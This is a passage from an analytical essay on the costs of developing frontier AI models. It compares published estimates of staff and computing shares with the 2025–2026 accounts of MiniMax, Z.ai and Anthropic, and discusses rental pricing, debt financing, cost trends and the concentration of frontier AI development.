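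An earlier measurement at the same institute supports this explanation. Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, found that development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs 913, for a multiplier of 1.5. Those models had a simpler process that consisted mostly of pretraining. (The 2026 paper describes the earlier result as development taking about 50% of total computing. The original figure was 50% of the energy of the final runs, or one-third of the total, so the increase was larger than the later paper suggests.)

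The Olmo models are much smaller than frontier models, and Olmo 3 comes in two sizes with two variants each, so its multiplier may not apply to a company like OpenAI. Still, a multiplier of 2.2 seems defensible for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and perhaps somewhat low for GPT-4. For a model developed in 2025 or later, with several stages of post-training, 5 or 6 is a better starting point.

### What a higher multiplier does to the staff share

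The multiplier matters so much because it scales the computing and leaves the staff cost alone. Suppose that staff made up 40% of GPT-4's development cost under a multiplier of 2.2. Computing would then be $88 million (2.2 times the $40 million final run) and staff about $59 million. The table shows how the staff share changes with the multiplier, first with that staff cost and then with twice the workload:

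| Experiment multiplier | Computing cost | Staff share | Staff share with workload doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $48 million | 55% | 71% |
| 2.2 | $88 million | 40% | 57% |
| 4 | $160 million | 27% | 42% |
| 5.6 | $224 million | 21% | 34% |
| 10 | $400 million | 13% | 23% |

Staff could be either the larger or the smaller part of the cost if the multiplier is within the authors' interval of 1.2 to 4. At a multiplier of 10, the staff share falls to 13%, and doubling the workload raises it only to 23%.

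The 13% is probably too low, however, because someone has to design and run the extra experiments. A multiplier taken from company-wide spending also counts computing used by researchers who aren't credited on the model, so it should be combined with the pay of the whole research staff. Combining it with the pay of only the model's listed contributors understates the cost of staff.

Even so, staff cost could hardly have risen enough to match a multiplier of 10. To stay at 40% of the total, it would have had to reach about $267 million, which would pay for roughly 800 years of full-time work at $330,000 a year. That is almost three years of full-time work on GPT-4 for each of its 284 credited contributors.

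## How the split compares with company accounts

Readers can check the paper's split between computing and staff costs against company accounts, which record developers' actual spending, though for a whole company rather than a single model.

### Computing and staff at three companies

Epoch AI compiled 2025 spending figures for three developers. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock market listing documents, and those for Anthropic come from articles in The Information, a technology news site. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars. "Inference" is the computing that answers customers' requests, and the last column is calculated from the others.

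| Company | Period | R&D computing | Staff | Inference | Other | Staff ÷ (staff + R&D computing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | first three quarters | 142 | 48 | 38 | 86 | 25% |
| Z.ai | first half | 183 | 72 | 9 | 48 | 28% |
| Anthropic | full year | 4,100 | 2,900, including other costs | 2,700 | counted under staff | at most 41% |

The last column is roughly comparable with the 29–49% staff share that Cottier and colleagues found. MiniMax and Z.ai are just below that range. Anthropic could be within it or well below it, depending on how much of the $2.9 billion went to things other than pay.

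This is only a rough test. The staff figures include everyone on the payroll, from salespeople to accountants, which makes the share too high for a comparison with research staff alone. The computing figures cover more than the development of one model, which makes the share too low. MiniMax and Z.ai also hire mostly in China, where pay is probably lower than in the American data behind the paper's estimates. (There is a puzzle in MiniMax's figures too. Denain and Wu put its R&D computing at $141 million over four quarters, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for three. If the four-quarter figure is right and spending was even, the staff share is about 31%.)

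Anthropic's row is the least certain, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for the company "somewhat speculative". Epoch AI added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses of $9.7 billion, then subtracted computing costs, which left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The projected loss was before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Companies often leave stock-based pay out of such a figure as well, and if Anthropic did so, 41% is not a true upper limit.

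Later evidence supports the row's revenue and computing figures but does not cover staff. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) gives Anthropic's audited 2025 revenue as $4.6 billion, so the press figure was about 2% too low. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites a separate report that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's $16 billion, which fits the computing total of $6.8 billion.

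### Anthropic's stock market filing

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to list its shares on the Nasdaq, and added third-quarter results a week later. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter, they cost 58% of revenue, or about $9.8 billion, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

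Combining these figures with the quarterly growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly give produces the following breakdown for 2026, in billions of dollars:

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | All other operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.8 | 7.7 |

These interim results are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. They also exclude most of Anthropic's reported net loss. Of the $104.0 billion the company lost on paper in nine months, $94.3 billion came from convertible notes and similar contracts, whose holders are owed shares that had risen in value. Dividing staff pay by total losses or expenses that include this charge would give a meaninglessly small share.

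"All other operating costs" is a loose upper limit on staff pay. In the third quarter it includes a $2.0 billion charge for a program in which Anthropic matches employees' charitable donations with company shares.

The company's adjusted profit gives an estimate of its stock-based pay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes stock-based pay and the charitable charges. That is a profit of about $2.5 billion, compared with an actual operating loss of $0.6 billion. Subtracting the charitable charges from the $3.1 billion difference leaves roughly $1.1 billion of stock-based pay for the quarter, provided the adjustment covers nothing else.

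Cash pay is harder to estimate. In May 2026 Epoch AI put Anthropic's revenue at about $14 million per employee, which implied two or three thousand employees at the time. If there were 5,000 by the third quarter, and each cost $400,000 a year in salary, taxes and benefits (twice the paper's assumption), cash pay would be $0.5 billion for the quarter and total staff cost about $1.6 billion.

The comparison also requires a figure for R&D computing alone. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the first-half computing bill went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. If two-thirds of the third-quarter bill was for R&D, R&D computing cost $6.6 billion, and staff made up about 20% of the combined cost of staff and R&D computing. The staff share rises to 25% if only half the bill was for R&D.

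For a staff share of 29%, the bottom of the paper's range, average cash pay would have to be about $1.3 million a year under the two-thirds assumption, which seems too high for a whole company. However, although the shares in the donation program go to charities, Anthropic gives them because its employees gave, so the charge could reasonably count as a cost of employing people. Including it would raise the staff share from 20% to 35%, at least for this quarter.

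### What a rental bill hides

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs, according to Epoch AI. A developer that rents pays for chips, servers, buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit in a single price. Its accounts therefore can't be split into the paper's components, and they don't list energy separately.

Outsiders can still put a rough upper limit on Anthropic's energy cost. Electricity makes up about 7% of the annual cost of a one-gigawatt data center, based on the inputs to Epoch AI's cost model. The same share of Anthropic's third-quarter bill would be about $0.7 billion, though the true figure is probably lower because part of the bill is other companies' profit.

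The cloud company's profit also distorts the comparison with staff. Cloud prices averaged about twice the paper's amortized estimates, so halving the R&D computing costs in the accounts makes them roughly comparable with the paper's figures. This raises the staff share to 40% for MiniMax and 44% for Z.ai, both well inside the paper's range, and raises the third-quarter estimate for Anthropic from 20% to 33%. Halving is probably too large a correction, since big customers pay less than the public price. But much of the gap could still come from renting, so the low staff shares in the accounts are weak evidence against the paper.

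Rental prices also change with the market. According to Rijo, $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing was under short-term commitments, which the company said cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. That was half of the quarter's computing bill. If the premium was 50%, the same computing would have cost about $1.7 billion less under long contracts, and staff would have made up a larger share of the total with no change in staff spending.

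Anthropic's later accounts may be easier to compare with the paper as the company leases more equipment directly. Strauss and O'Reilly describe a shift from cloud services, which Anthropic records as an expense when the capacity becomes available, toward leases, which it treats more like investments in equipment. These include $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs. Spreading the cost of equipment over time is closer to how the paper amortizes hardware.

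### Who receives the money

When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, it pays manufacturing partners for the chips, builders for the data center and utilities for the power, and no cloud company takes a margin. Meta is in a similar position for the hardware it owns, but since late 2025 it has also signed large deals to rent computing capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

When a developer rents computing power, it pays the cloud company, which then pays the suppliers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that draws on Zitron's account of OpenAI's audited statements, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Anthropic spreads its payments among more companies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud and $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to SpaceX, and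 Rijo puts its commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion.

Two of these suppliers, Google and SpaceX, also develop their own language models, so part of what Anthropic spends on computing goes to its competitors.

The newer leases involve lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one arrangement for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created for the deal. That company buys the racks, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and uses the lease payments to repay the investors with interest. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the buildings. Fluidstack rents space from data center developers such as TeraWulf, which use the rent to repay their own lenders.

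The 2024 paper leaves out interest, which is a real cost here. About $24 billion of the TPU debt carries interest at 5.75% a year, and $4.5 billion at 8.5%. If all of that money were drawn and none yet repaid, the interest on those two portions would be about $1.8 billion a year, roughly three times the electricity bill of a one-gigawatt site.

### Spending against the 2024 trend

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortized cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The cost would be about $560 million if it grew 2.0 times a year, and about $2.3 billion if it grew 2.9 times a year.

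Cottier and co-authors thought a $1 billion training run might come sooner, partly because the cloud-price estimates started higher. They also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

Publicly known training costs lag behind both forecasts. On the trend, the most expensive run would cost almost 19 times as much as GPT-4 by July 2026, but Poleg put the most expensive run on record at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. This doesn't show that the trend has slowed, because Epoch AI has only limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025. A company may already have carried out a billion-dollar run whose cost outsiders can't estimate.

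Company spending on computing has grown faster than the trend. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. He found that OpenAI's grew about threefold a year, which fits the testimony of its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026.

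These figures cover a company's whole computing bill, so they can grow faster than the cost of its largest training run. One would expect this gap at companies that have gained many customers and now experiment much more around each final run.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than spending on computing. According to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that uses Epoch AI's data, headcount has grown by a factor of 1.7 a year at OpenAI and 3 a year at Anthropic. For total staff pay to grow as fast as that spending, average pay would have to rise by about 76% a year at OpenAI and 33% at Anthropic.

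Anthropic's pay could have risen that fast for a while, given the growth in the value of its shares. Competition for researchers has also been intense, and in 2025 Meta offered what Epoch AI calls "enormous compensation packages". An increase of 76% every year across a whole company is much harder to believe, so staff pay at OpenAI has probably grown more slowly than total spending on computing. It is less certain that pay has grown more slowly than spending on R&D computing, because some of the growth in total spending came from serving customers.

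The headcount figures support the paper's warning against extrapolating from the similar staff shares of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Who can afford the frontier

Cottier and colleagues infer from the growth in cost that only a handful of large companies and government institutions can afford to develop frontier models. The company accounts mostly support this. Anthropic's spending on R&D computing in 2025 was more than ten times the annual rate at either MiniMax or Z.ai. By November 2026, Anthropic had about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

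But a developer can borrow the money or raise it by selling shares. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, and Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. That would pay for about a year and a half of computing at its third-quarter rate of spending.

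But the debt depended on larger companies. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on the TPUs if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. A new developer without such backers would pay more to borrow, if it could borrow at all. A developer therefore needs to persuade a few suppliers and lenders more than it needs cash in hand, and very few organizations can do that.

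AI computing is less concentrated than the spending might suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had perhaps 15–20% between them. Epoch AI illustrates, but does not forecast, how that share could grow. If it began at 20% and the two companies' computing grew a third faster than the world's, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

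Cottier and colleagues write that concentrating frontier development among a few developers could make it easier for them to coordinate on responsible development. But it also raises concerns about a lack of public oversight of a powerful technology, and it could narrow the range of views that shape it, especially those from universities.

The argument about coordination is the weaker of the two on this evidence. An agreement is easier to negotiate and monitor with few parties, but that doesn't give them a reason to agree. Companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars need revenue to meet those commitments. The ties between suppliers and developers could help or undermine an agreement. A company that provides a rival's computing has some power to hold that rival to an agreement, but also a motive to use that power for its own advantage.

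The concern about oversight has more direct support. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or how much of its contracted computing capacity is in use. Anthropic has since started to fill part of this gap voluntarily. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing, and it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. A stock market listing alone would not provide this information. Google and Meta have long been public companies, and Epoch AI can still only guess how much of their computing goes to frontier AI.
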